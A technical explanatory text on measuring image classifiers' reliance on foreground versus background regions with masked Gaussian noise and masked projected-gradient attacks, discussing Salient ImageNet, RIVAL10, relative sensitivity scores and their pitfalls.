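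This curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so the researchers plotted two-dimensional slices of deep networks' boundaries instead of measuring it. The slices were nearly flat except at the corners. Their measurements of perturbation size are better evidence. For 1,000 images per network, they divided the size of the semi-random perturbation by the distance to the boundary and then by √(d/m), so that 1 means perfect agreement with the linear rule. When m was a quarter of d, the average was 1.00 for VGG-19, a deep network trained on ImageNet. When m was a hundredth of d, it was 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.08. LeNet, a much smaller network, averaged 1.05 on handwritten digits when m was a hundredth of d, but the standard deviation was 0.34, so the rule is less accurate for single images with LeNet.

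Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the theory to noise that is stronger on some pixels than on others. They also replaced the curvature condition with the local condition that the boundary fits between two parallel planes near the photograph. They tested the predictions for several kinds of uniform noise on VGG-19, reusing a constant of 0.72 that they had fitted to a linear classifier of digits. The predictions of the network's robustness were accurate on 200 ImageNet photographs. Rounding pixel values coarsely acts much like adding noise, and in a test on 8,000 photographs, most kept their label when encoded with as few as 3 bits.

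Franceschi and colleagues' last experiment is the closest to a noise test on a feature. They added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same overall strength in each. The theory predicts that noise causes errors 15% of the time at an l2 size between ½√d and 2√d times the distance to the boundary, as long as the network is not unusually sensitive or insensitive to white pixels. The results for VGG-19 roughly matched this prediction, but photographs with many white pixels sometimes needed more noise than the upper limit. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that this is because white pixels are often in the background. If so, the network gave those pixels less weight than the image as a whole, which is the kind of difference a feature test is meant to detect.

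### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The linear formula also works backwards. If noise of strength σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the distance to the boundary is

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue from this that nobody should find it strange when tiny optimised perturbations fool a network that makes some mistakes in noise. In their example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 thumbnail the noise itself has a size of about 5.5, more than 20 times as large.

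Researchers tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within a size limit. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. For one photograph of a panda, noise at σ = 0.08 produced "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which implies a distance of 0.246 to that class. An attack aimed at "miniature poodle" succeeded at 0.189, but an attack allowed to reach any class found "indri" at only 0.024. The error rate for one wrong class therefore estimates the distance to that class, but the boundary with another class may be far closer.

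For a feature test, the formula is most useful as a warning about results that show no errors. If an experimenter adds noise at σ = 0.25 to one photograph 1,000 times and sees no errors, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%. For a linear classifier, that rate would put the nearest error at an l2 distance of 0.69, less than a hundredth of the noise's l2 size.

Inferring the distance to the nearest errors from performance in noise is less reliable for adversarially trained networks. In Ford and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the linear prediction, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits had become more robust to small optimised perturbations but no more robust to noise, which Ford and colleagues attributed to a boundary that isn't close to flat. This matters for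 feature tests because those by Moayeri and colleagues and by Singla and Feizi included adversarially trained networks.

The error rate under random noise can be a poor guide to how close the nearest error is. Imagine that a classifier labels a photograph correctly at every point within an l2 distance of 90 and wrongly everywhere beyond. Noise of size 97 then causes an error nearly every time, but no perturbation smaller than 90 does. A classifier could behave somewhat like this when noise simply makes the photograph too hard to recognise. In the opposite case, a small region of misclassified images lies close to the photograph. An optimiser may find this region, but random noise almost never lands in it.

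Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. If the error rate in noise is μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. At σ = 0.25 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.58. The inequality does not limit how far the original photograph is from an error. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a related result for artificial data on a sphere: for any model, the error rate on test points sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error.

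Newer measurements also show the gap but fit the linear formula less well. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) took ImageNet photographs that a gradient attack could make a network misclassify and applied 2,000 random perturbations to each, at up to 10 times the attack's size. At least one of the 2,000 caused an error in only 2.5% of photographs for ResNet50 and 1.4% for VGG19. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained to separate two classes, the typical figure was 2.6% of images at 5 times the attack's size and 41% at 10 times.

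The last number is much too high for a flat boundary. If the noise is 10 times as large as the distance to the boundary, noise on a thumbnail would have to reach 5.5 standard deviations in the boundary's direction to cause an error, and 2,000 draws would produce an error for about one image in 30,000. Curved boundaries could explain the difference, and so could attacks that missed the nearest error. If the true distances were half of what the attacks found, the boundary would be only 2.8 standard deviations away, and 2,000 draws would produce an error for nearly every image. Because a modest mistake in measuring the distance can change the predicted error rate this much, anyone comparing the two tests should run a strong attack before concluding that a network's boundary isn't locally flat.

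### Two regions and two rankings

All these results compare noise with attacks on a single set of pixels. A feature test compares two sets, such as the duck and the water, and in the linear model its result can depend on how the experimenter matches the perturbation sizes. The following calculation illustrates this but is not a published finding, although its formula for noise is a special case of a theorem by Franceschi and colleagues.

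Let w_S be the weights on the pixel values inside the mask. Noise inside the mask shifts the margin by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w_S‖₂, and an optimised perturbation there lowers it by up to ε‖w_S‖₂. At equal σ, or at equal ε, the region with the larger ‖w_S‖₂ appears more sensitive. This norm measures the region's total weight, which can be large just because the region contains many pixels.

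Matching noise by l2 size gives a different ranking. Noise of size s has σ = s/√k, so the shift it causes has standard deviation s‖w_S‖₂/√k. The factor ‖w_S‖₂/√k is the root-mean-square weight per pixel value, which doesn't grow with area.

Suppose the foreground covers a quarter of the photograph and has a weight norm of 1, while the background covers the rest and has a weight norm of 1.5. The table gives the standard deviation of the change in the margin for noise, and the largest possible drop in the margin for the optimised perturbation.

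| Perturbation | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at σ = 0.25 on each | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Noise of l2 size 49 on each | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Optimised perturbation of l2 size 0.5 on each | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With a margin of 0.5, noise with the same σ in both regions causes errors 2.3% of the time on the foreground and 9.1% on the background. When the noise has the same l2 size in both regions, the foreground error rate is still 2.3%, but the background rate falls to 1.0%. The gradient test agrees with equal-σ noise that the classifier is more sensitive to the background, since a perturbation of size 0.33 causes an error there, compared with 0.5 on the foreground.

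An experimenter who used equal l2 sizes in both tests would therefore get opposite answers, with no mistake in either test. This happens whenever the larger region's weight norm exceeds the smaller region's by a factor of less than the square root of the area ratio, here √3, or about 1.73. Giving the optimised perturbation the same average change per pixel value in each region would favour the larger region even more, so the conflict would remain, because the effects of an optimised pattern add up over a larger area while those of noise partly cancel.

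The semi-random result provides a baseline for attacks restricted to a mask. Such an attack is like one restricted to k random patterns, except that the experimenter has chosen the patterns for a reason. If the weights were spread evenly over the photograph, a region's weight norm would be √(k/n) times the total. The total in the example is 1.80, so an even spread would give the foreground 0.90 and the background 1.56. The actual norms are 1 and 1.5. The foreground therefore has slightly more weight than its area would suggest, and the background has the larger effect in the gradient test only because it is three times as large.

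### Sensitivity is not contribution

Even a perfect measurement of ‖w_S‖₂, the norm of a region's weights, would not show how much the region adds to the score. In a linear classifier, the region's contribution is the sum of wᵢxᵢ over its pixels, which, unlike the norm, depends on what the image contains.

Suppose a uniformly grey region has 10,000 values, each equal to 0.5. If every weight is 0.01, the region adds 50 to the margin. If half the weights are −0.01 instead, it adds nothing. The weight norm is 1 in both cases, so noise at σ = 0.25 shifts the margin by a random amount with standard deviation 0.25, and an optimised perturbation of size 0.5 lowers it by 0.5. Both tests therefore give the same results whether the region contributes 50 or 0.

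Adding random noise to the water doesn't measure the water's contribution to the score, because the noise has a mean of zero. The average of wᵢ(xᵢ + σzᵢ) over many draws is wᵢxᵢ, so the noise makes the score vary but leaves its expected value unchanged. The gradient test doesn't measure the contribution either, because the best pattern depends only on the weights wᵢ, while the contribution also depends on the pixel values xᵢ. To remove a contribution, an experimenter has to replace the content of the region.

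A classifier's reliance on a region depends on how the region's contribution varies between photographs and whether that variation follows the class. If the grey region looks the same in every photograph, like the grey strip described earlier, its 50 points act as part of the constant b, so contributing them doesn't mean the classifier relies on the region.

### Where networks depart from the linear case

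In a network, the gradient takes the place of w, and it differs from one photograph to the next. It also changes as a perturbation grows. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyse this with a Taylor expansion of a network's confidence in a class. Applied to the margin, with g for the gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives, it reads

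M(x + δ) ≈ M(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The first-order term g·δ is the linear case. For noise, the second-order term averages ½σ² times the trace of H, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each pixel value. Noise with a mean of zero can therefore lower the expected margin of a nonlinear classifier. For an optimised perturbation of size ε, the second-order term can lower the margin by at most ½ε² times the strongest downward curvature in any direction.

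These quantities can differ greatly. Suppose every pixel value has a second derivative of −0.001 and there are no cross terms. Over a whole 224 by 224 image, the trace is about −150, so noise at σ = 0.25 lowers the margin by 4.7 on average, enough to overturn the drake's margin of 2.7. For an optimised perturbation of size 0.5, the same curvature lowers the margin by about 0.0001. A network can therefore respond almost linearly to a small optimised perturbation and still lose accuracy steadily in strong noise, because slight curvature adds up over so many pixels. The expansion is reliable only near the original image, and many networks consist of linear pieces whose second derivatives are zero except at the joins. In those networks, strong noise can have a similar effect by moving the image across many joins.

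Because of the cross terms in H, the effect of perturbing two regions together can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Noise on the bird can change how sensitive the network is to changes in the water, whereas in the linear model that sensitivity doesn't depend on the rest of the photograph.

Training also changes the relationship between the tests. In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training on noisy images and adversarial training both increased the amount of noise the network could tolerate and its distance to the nearest error. Noise training had more effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. Sutton and colleagues, however, found that even large amounts of noise training did little to reduce vulnerability to attack and greatly reduced accuracy. A network trained on noise may still recognise a duck when noise is added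 to the water because it has learned to ignore the noise, even though it relies on the water to recognise ducks.

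## Running a noise test on part of an image

A noise test on the duck photographs takes only a few lines of code, but the result depends on the quality of the masks, the strength of the noise, the choice of photographs and how the classifier was trained.

### The procedure

Before running the test, the experimenter needs a mask for every photograph. Moayeri and colleagues built RIVAL10, which has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes such as ship, bird and truck. Workers outlined the whole object and also attributes such as beaks and wheels. To qualify, they had to outline five test images with an average overlap of at least 0.7 with reference masks. Overlap is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. Later checks averaged 0.745, so about a quarter of the combined area belonged to only one of the two masks. With errors this large, some of the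 noise meant for a beak lands on the background. Repeating the test with slightly larger and smaller masks shows whether these errors change the result.

The noise levels should run from one that barely affects accuracy to one that ruins it. Moayeri and colleagues used seven equally spaced values of σ, from 30/255 to 210/255. Singla and Feizi ran most of their tests at σ = 0.25 but plotted some curves up to σ = 2. Without added noise, one of their networks correctly labelled every photograph in the classes "triumphal arch" and "ostrich". With noise at σ = 2 on the spurious features, it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

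For each photograph, region and noise level, the experimenter adds the masked noise, clips the result and records the classifier's prediction, then repeats this with fresh noise. Moayeri and colleagues used ten draws per photograph at each of seven noise levels. With about 5,000 test photographs, that gives about 350,000 trials per network.

Extra draws are no substitute for extra photographs. With N photographs and R draws of each, the standard error of the measured accuracy is roughly

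√((B + W/R)/N)

where W is the average variance between draws of the same photograph, and B is the variance between photographs in how often the classifier gets a noisy copy right. Suppose accuracy is 70% and B and W are equal, at 0.105 each. With 65 photographs and one draw, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. Ten draws reduce it only to 4.2 points, but ten times as many photographs reduce it to 1.8.

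Finally, the experimenter plots accuracy against σ, with one curve for each region and one for the matched control. All the curves start at the accuracy on photographs without added noise. They may cross, which a test at a single σ would not show.

### What Gaussian noise damages

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different spatial frequencies, from broad gradients to alternations between neighbouring pixels. Independent Gaussian noise has a flat spectrum, with the same average energy at every frequency. This remains true inside a mask, because the noise values are still independent. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that low frequencies dominate natural images. Noise therefore obscures the finest detail first.

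A common approximation is that the energy in a photograph falls with the square of the frequency. In a 224 by 224 image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, noise at σ = 0.25 would then be stronger than the image at every frequency above about 39 cycles per image width, where stripes are less than about 3 pixels wide. The noise would be stronger only above about 83 cycles at σ = 30/255, but above about 12 cycles, where stripes are 9 pixels wide, at σ = 210/255. These figures ignore clipping. A classifier may still detect a fine pattern that repeats regularly, such as the bars of a fence, because its energy is concentrated at a few frequencies.

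A noise test is therefore partly a test of reliance on fine detail. Noise at σ = 0.25 can hide the texture of a duck's plumage but leave its outline and the colour of the pond clear. This is why the test would not reveal that the classifier that averages the water's blue values relies on the water. Backgrounds are often out of focus, so they have little fine detail for noise to hide. Noise can still cause errors there by adding detail, for example by making water look like gravel.

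Clipping also affects coarse features, because it brightens dark pixels on average and darkens bright ones. At σ = 210/255, black pixels rise to an average of 0.28 and white ones fall to 0.72, which removes more than half the contrast between them. At the top of Moayeri and colleagues' range, the noise test therefore also measures sensitivity to low contrast.

Training can change how a network responds to different frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) compared three networks that classify CIFAR-10 thumbnails, one trained normally, one trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially. The perturbations differed in frequency but all had an l2 size of 4. Noise training and adversarial training both greatly improved robustness at high frequencies and reduced it at the lowest ones. According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions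 with frequency biased models*, this kind of training makes a network rely less on high-frequency features and considerably lowers its accuracy on clean images. This helps explain how a network trained on noise can do well in the noise test while still relying on the water.

### How the noise level selects a frequency band

The strength of the noise also determines which of the classifier's responses the test can detect. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analyse this in terms of how rapidly the classifier's output rises and falls as a single pixel value changes. This is a different kind of frequency from that of patterns across the picture.

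Averaging the output over many noisy copies smooths out its rapid variations. If part of the output varies with frequency ω, measured in cycles per unit of pixel value, averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies that part by exp(−2π²σ²ω²). For a part that completes one cycle as the pixel goes from black to white, the factor is 0.82 at σ = 0.1, 0.29 at σ = 0.25 and less than 0.01 at σ = 0.5.

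Mehrpanah and colleagues study methods that score each pixel's importance from the classifier's gradients, including SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradient over noisy copies of the image. Taking the gradient amplifies rapid variations and adding noise suppresses them, so the method mostly responds to a band of frequencies in between. It weights each frequency by ω² exp(−8π²σ²ω²), which is highest at about 0.11/σ, or 1.1 cycles at σ = 0.1 and 0.45 cycles at σ = 0.25. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that changing σ can produce contradictory explanations for the same classifier and image.

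A noise test on a region uses no gradients, so at any one σ it just suppresses variations above a certain frequency. But the difference between results at two noise levels reflects a band of frequencies, those that the stronger noise suppresses and the weaker noise does not. Accuracy follows this theory only loosely, because it depends on whether each margin crosses zero and because clipping gives different pixels different noise. Still, the theory is a good reason to expect that the ranking of two regions may depend on σ.

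Mehrpanah and colleagues propose choosing the σ that best matches the classifier's own frequencies or combining explanations from many values of σ. For a noise test, showing the whole curve is simpler.

### Ducks, finches and equal l2 sizes

To get masks for far more classes than they could outline by hand, Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five units in the network's second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class's score. Crowd workers then labelled each unit's feature as core or spurious, and found 160 spurious features in 93 classes. To test each feature, Singla and Feizi used the 65 training photographs of the class that activated its unit most strongly, with the activation maps as soft masks. They called the resulting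 dataset Salient ImageNet.

They then tested an ordinary ResNet-50 with noise of σ = 0.25. Its accuracy on undisturbed photographs of drakes was 95.4%. Noise on any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points (27 of the 65 photographs). Noise on any core feature, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points (three photographs). In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core feature did.

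That criterion is fairly loose, since one such pair among a class's five features is enough to meet it. A sample of 65 photographs also leaves a standard error of several points, but the gap for drakes is much too large to be explained by sampling error. A more serious problem is that the core masks were often smaller or fainter, so noise at the same σ had a smaller l2 size on core features than on spurious ones.

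Singla and Feizi therefore repeated the comparison for 15 of the classes, raising σ on the core features where necessary until the average l2 sizes were similar. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for one core and one spurious feature in six of these classes.

| Class | Core, σ = 0.25 | Core, σ raised | Spurious, σ = 0.25 | Matched l2 sizes (core, spurious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
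| Drake | 4.6 | 16.9 | 46.2 | 54.7, 55.2 |
| Wok | 1.5 | 3.1 | 46.2 | 51.4, 49.0 |
| Bulbul | 4.6 | 29.2 | 27.7 | 48.2, 48.7 |
| Jacamar | 0 | 38.5 | 21.5 | 54.7, 53.5 |
| Coucal | 0 | 41.5 | 27.7 | 54.3, 54.9 |
| House finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 | 49.5, 49.5 |

Singla and Feizi describe the trends as similar to those at equal σ. This is true for drakes and ten other classes, where the spurious feature still caused the larger drop. But the order reversed for house finch, coucal, jacamar and bulbul, though for bulbul the margin was a single photograph. The gap of at least 20 points remained in only seven of the 15 classes.

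Tests at equal σ compare the total weight of two regions, while tests at equal l2 size compare their weight per pixel, so the reversals don't make the results at equal σ wrong. However, the figure of 34 classes depends on the choice of σ as the measure of equal noise. The finding for drakes is stronger because it holds under both measures.

### Comparing the same photographs

In *Core Risk Minimization*, Singla and colleagues revised Salient ImageNet's two overall scores because of three problems. Core accuracy is accuracy with noise on the spurious features, and spurious accuracy is accuracy with noise on the core features. First, the original study computed the two scores on different photographs, so a gap between them could reflect the photographs rather than the network. Second, the spurious masks were less reliable than the core masks. When Singla and colleagues extended the dataset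 to all 1,000 classes, workers confirmed that the maps consistently highlighted the same thing for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones. Third, the core and spurious masks could overlap, so noise meant for the background sometimes covered much of the object.

The revised test uses the same photographs for both scores. Singla and colleagues enlarge the core mask by replacing each value with the highest value in the surrounding square of 5 by 5 pixels, 15 times in a row, and treat everything outside the enlarged mask as non-core. This extends the mask by up to 30 pixels in every direction, which is a lot in an image 224 pixels wide. Water close to the duck may now count as core, while any part of the duck that the enlarged mask still misses counts as non-core. The comparison is fairer, but it no longer isolates the features that workers had labelled spurious.

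The revised study is also much larger, covering 42 networks and about 227,000 photographs from 985 classes, although it uses only one noise level, σ = 0.25. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, two convolutional networks, differ by 0.37 points in accuracy on photographs without noise but by 9.23 points in core accuracy. EfficientNet-B4 was 4 points more accurate with noise outside the core than with no noise, perhaps because the noise hid misleading surroundings.

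### Relative foreground sensitivity

A network that tolerates noise well everywhere can show only a small gap between regions, whatever it relies on. To compare networks with different noise tolerance, Moayeri and colleagues defined relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_fg is accuracy with noise on the foreground, a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. If ā is above one half, the largest gap is 2(1 − ā), which occurs when a_bg is 1 and a_fg is 2ā − 1. If ā is below one half, it is 2ā, which occurs when a_bg is 2ā and a_fg is 0. RFS therefore runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that foreground noise lowers accuracy more than background noise does. Singla and colleagues' relative core sensitivity (RCS) uses the same formula, with core accuracy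 in place of a_bg and spurious accuracy in place of a_fg.

| Accuracy with foreground noise | Accuracy with background noise | Gap | Largest possible gap | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The network in the last row has the highest RFS, although its gap is only a tenth as large as the others. When average accuracy is above one half, the formula equals the difference between the two error rates divided by their sum. Error rates of 3% under foreground noise and 1% under background noise give 2/4, or 0.5. In a test of 100 photographs, those rates amount to three errors and one error. One more error under background noise would lower the RFS to 0.2, and one fewer would raise it to 1.

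RFS also doesn't account for the network's error rate without noise. Suppose foreground noise raises the error rate by 10 percentage points and background noise raises it by 5. If the network already gets 1% of undisturbed photographs wrong, the error rates are 11% and 6% and the RFS is 0.29. If it gets 10% wrong, they are 20% and 15% and the RFS is 0.14, even though the noise raised the error rates by the same amounts. Reports of RFS should therefore include the accuracy under each kind of noise and on undisturbed photographs.

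Moayeri and colleagues also compute RFS for single photographs, using the probability the network assigns to the correct class in place of accuracy. For photographs of ships, several networks of similar size were often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the ship. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the networks' predictions also highlighted water and coasts. On average, however, these maps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree in all the networks, despite large differences in RFS, so the two methods evidently measure different things.

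### Adversarially trained ResNets

For the RIVAL10 comparison, Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's learned features fixed and trained only a new final layer for the ten classes. All the networks then exceeded 90% accuracy. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, much lower than that of ordinary ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater vulnerability to attack. They suggest that adversarially trained ResNets make more use of background information.

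They also repeated the test with equal l2 sizes in both regions, at eight sizes from 25 to 200. The trends were nearly identical, though the differences between classes were slightly smaller. This is evidence that differences in area didn't produce the result, but the l2 sizes in the two regions can't match exactly at the upper end, because clipping limits the noise. If a duck fills a quarter of a photograph, clipped Gaussian noise on it can reach an average l2 size of only about 97 if the duck is mid-grey, or 137 if it is black or white. A size of 200 for such a photograph can only be the size before clipping.

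Singla and colleagues report a similar but smaller effect, with average RCS falling from 0.44 for ordinary ResNets to 0.38 for adversarially trained ones. In their results for individual networks, the whole fall comes from those trained at ε = 3.

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 85.4% | 78.7% | 48.2% | 0.42 |
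| ResNet-18, ε = 1 | 86.4% | 75.4% | 39.1% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, ε = 3 | 80.8% | 72.8% | 48.0% | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 1 | 91.7% | 84.6% | 56.1% | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 3 | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |

The networks trained at ε = 3 also make more mistakes on photographs without added noise, which lowers RCS by itself. Comparing each network's losses with its own accuracy before the noise gives opposite results for the two architectures. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 4.5 times as much accuracy from noise on the core as from noise outside it. For the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3, the ratio was 5.1, so by this measure it was slightly less sensitive to the surroundings. For ResNet-18, the ratio fell from 5.5 to 4.1, which agrees with the published conclusion. These ratios are a rough check and not a better metric, but they make Singla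 and colleagues' support for the RIVAL10 finding look rather weak.

The lower RFS on RIVAL10 itself is harder to attribute to errors the models make without noise. Those errors could account for part of it at ε = 3, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 93.8% without noise, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary one. But Moayeri and colleagues found that training at ε = 1 lowered RFS by about as much, even though that ResNet-50 scored 97.3%.

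The frequency results suggest another possible explanation. If ordinary ResNets depend on fine detail mainly in the object, then adversarial training, which reduces dependence on fine detail, would make noise on the object less harmful. RFS would then fall even if the network used the background no more than before. This is a conjecture, and Moayeri and colleagues' test with greyed-out backgrounds does suggest that the network uses the background more after adversarial training. The noise test alone shows that adversarial training changes the network's relative sensitivity to noise in the two regions, but not how much it changes the network's reliance on them.

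### The disagreement over transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets distant patches influence each other directly. On RIVAL10, transformers' RFS rose with the noise level, while ResNets' RFS stayed mostly stable. Moayeri and colleagues interpret this as transformers adapting to the noise and relying less on the background. But Singla and colleagues found an average RCS of 0.23 for transformers and 0.41 for convolutional networks, and concluded that transformers rely more on spurious features.

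Most of the apparent conflict comes from the difference in noise levels. Singla and colleagues tested only σ = 0.25, or about 64/255, which is close to the second-lowest of Moayeri and colleagues' seven levels. At low noise, Moayeri and colleagues also found that transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets. Transformers' advantage on RIVAL10 appears at noise levels that Singla and colleagues didn't test.

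The score is also least reliable for transformers at low noise levels, because they tolerate noise so well. In Singla and colleagues' results, DeiT-B, a transformer trained with heavy data augmentation, lost 1.1 points of accuracy from noise outside the core and 4.1 points from noise on it. Its error rates under noise were 5.4% and 8.4%, but it already misclassified 4.2% of undisturbed photographs, and those errors help keep its RCS down to 0.22. Noise on the core reduced its accuracy 3.7 times as much as noise outside it, compared with 4.5 times for the ordinary ResNet-50. By this measure, the transformer is still less focused on the core than the ResNet-50, but the difference is much smaller than the one between their RCS values of 0.22 and 0.46.

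The results also depend on which transformers a study includes. Both studies found lower scores for DeiTs than for the original vision transformers (ViTs). Nine of the 20 transformers in the later study were DeiTs or networks trained similarly, and they averaged about 0.20, while the five ViTs with ordinary supervised training averaged 0.30. Both groups suspect that heavy augmentation makes networks more sensitive to backgrounds. Singla and colleagues also found similar scores for transformers and ResNets when both were trained without labels, using the methods DINO and MoCo-v3. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that transformers rely more, or less, on backgrounds than convolutional networks do.

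Differences in the tasks may also contribute. RIVAL10 has ten quite different classes, and a network might tell a ship from a frog using cues that wouldn't separate two kinds of duck. Moayeri and colleagues say they can't predict how their results would change on a harder task. Singla and colleagues left the networks unchanged and used ImageNet's finer classes, so their results are more relevant to the networks people use.

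### Training on the same kind of noise

Singla and colleagues also tried to make ResNet-50 rely more on core features. During training, they added noise outside the core in randomly chosen batches and penalised large gradients in that region. Over four runs, core accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.9% and RCS from 0.62 to 0.76, while accuracy on photographs without added noise hardly changed.

This result suggests that the networks rely less on surroundings, but it may partly reflect tolerance to noise, because they were trained on the same kind of noise that the test used. The gradient penalty alone, without noisy training images, raised core accuracy by only 2.4 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. With both methods together, accuracy under noise on the core fell from 12.1% to 9.0%, which general noise tolerance wouldn't explain, but this change was also close to the variation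 between runs. Replacing the background with one from another photograph would be a better test of whether these networks rely on it less, because they weren't trained on that change.

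## Running a gradient test on part of an image

A gradient test on the water searches for the most harmful pattern instead of drawing patterns at random, as the noise test does. If the search fails, the water looks unimportant even when the classifier relies on it. The experimenter also has to work out whether a pattern found by a successful search changed anything that the classifier uses in ordinary photographs.

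### Projected gradient descent inside a mask

The standard search method is projected gradient descent. It needs a photograph x, a binary mask m, a size limit ε and a step length α, and it builds up a perturbation δ as follows:

1. Start from a random δ inside the mask, with an l2 size of at most ε.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the perturbed image x + δ.
3. Set g to zero outside the mask.
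4. Divide g by its l2 norm, multiply it by α and add the result to δ.
5. If δ is now larger than ε, multiply it by ε/‖δ‖₂ to bring it back to the limit.
6. Clip x + δ so that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.
7. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, then start again from a new random δ.

For example, if ε = 0.5 and α = 0.1, step 4 might increase the size of δ to 0.58, and step 5 would then multiply every entry by 0.86. Clipping can't push δ back over the limit, because it only moves pixel values towards their originals.

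Masking the gradient has to come before normalising it. If the part of the gradient that falls on the water has a tenth of the full gradient's norm, normalising first makes every step on the water a tenth of the intended length. The search then moves a shorter distance in regions where the gradient is weak, which makes them look more robust than they are. Tong and colleagues mask first. They also put the channel normalisation inside the network as its first layer, so that ε applies to the pixel values themselves.

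In the gradient test's formula, the limit applies to d ⊙ m, so a soft mask restricts the search only where it is exactly 0. Where the mask is 0.1, for example, the search can make d ten times larger and cancel the mask's effect. The experimenter can limit ‖d‖₂ instead, so that a change of a given size uses more of the limit where the mask is faint, or make the mask binary by choosing a threshold.

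The steps need to add up to several times ε, or the search can't get far from its starting point. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used 100 steps of 0.1 for their main experiment. The total, 10, is 20 times their ε of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 thumbnails but only about three times their ε of 3 for larger photographs. For adversarial training, where each search has to be quick, they used seven steps of ε/5. These settings are a poor choice for a test because the steps total only 1.4ε, which isn't enough to cross from one side of the allowed range to the other.

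Restarts help because the loss usually has many local peaks. The experimenter counts a photograph as an error if any start succeeds, rather than averaging over draws as in the noise test, because the goal is to find out whether a harmful pattern exists, not how common such patterns are.

### One number per photograph

Testing at a single ε can miss a difference between two regions, so the experimenter should find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds for each photograph and region. The experimenter can do this by repeatedly halving the interval. If the attack succeeds at ε = 1, the next test is at 0.5, and if that fails, the next is at 0.75. Some attacks adjust ε automatically as they run.

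These sizes also give the full curve of error rate against ε, since the error rate at any ε is the share of photographs whose smallest successful size is at most ε. Photographs that the classifier already gets wrong count as 0. The median is the ε at which the curve crosses 50%. It is more useful than the mean because the attack may fail on some photographs at every size tested, which leaves no known value to average for them. The median can still be found if the attack succeeds on at least half of the photographs.

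The size of the smallest perturbation that fools a network varies a lot between images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) trained extra copies of a CIFAR-10 network and used their gradients to find the smallest perturbation that fooled the original. The average l2 size was 0.38 for an ordinary network (standard deviation 0.21) and 1.61 for an adversarially trained one (standard deviation 0.81). A test at ε = 0.5 alone would probably fool the first network on most images and the second on few, and it wouldn't show how much larger the perturbation would have to be to fool them on the rest.

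### Failed searches that look like robustness

The simplest mistake is stopping the attack too soon. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Top-GAP*, trained a network to base its answers on a limited number of positions in the image. On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 51.7% after 20 steps of projected gradient descent, the figure given in the abstract, but only 31.3% after 50. It is unclear whether accuracy would have fallen further after 500 steps. Testing this would mean adding steps until accuracy stops falling. Ilyas and colleagues did this for one of their networks, using up to 2,500 steps and trying several step sizes, and accuracy levelled off at 48.27%.

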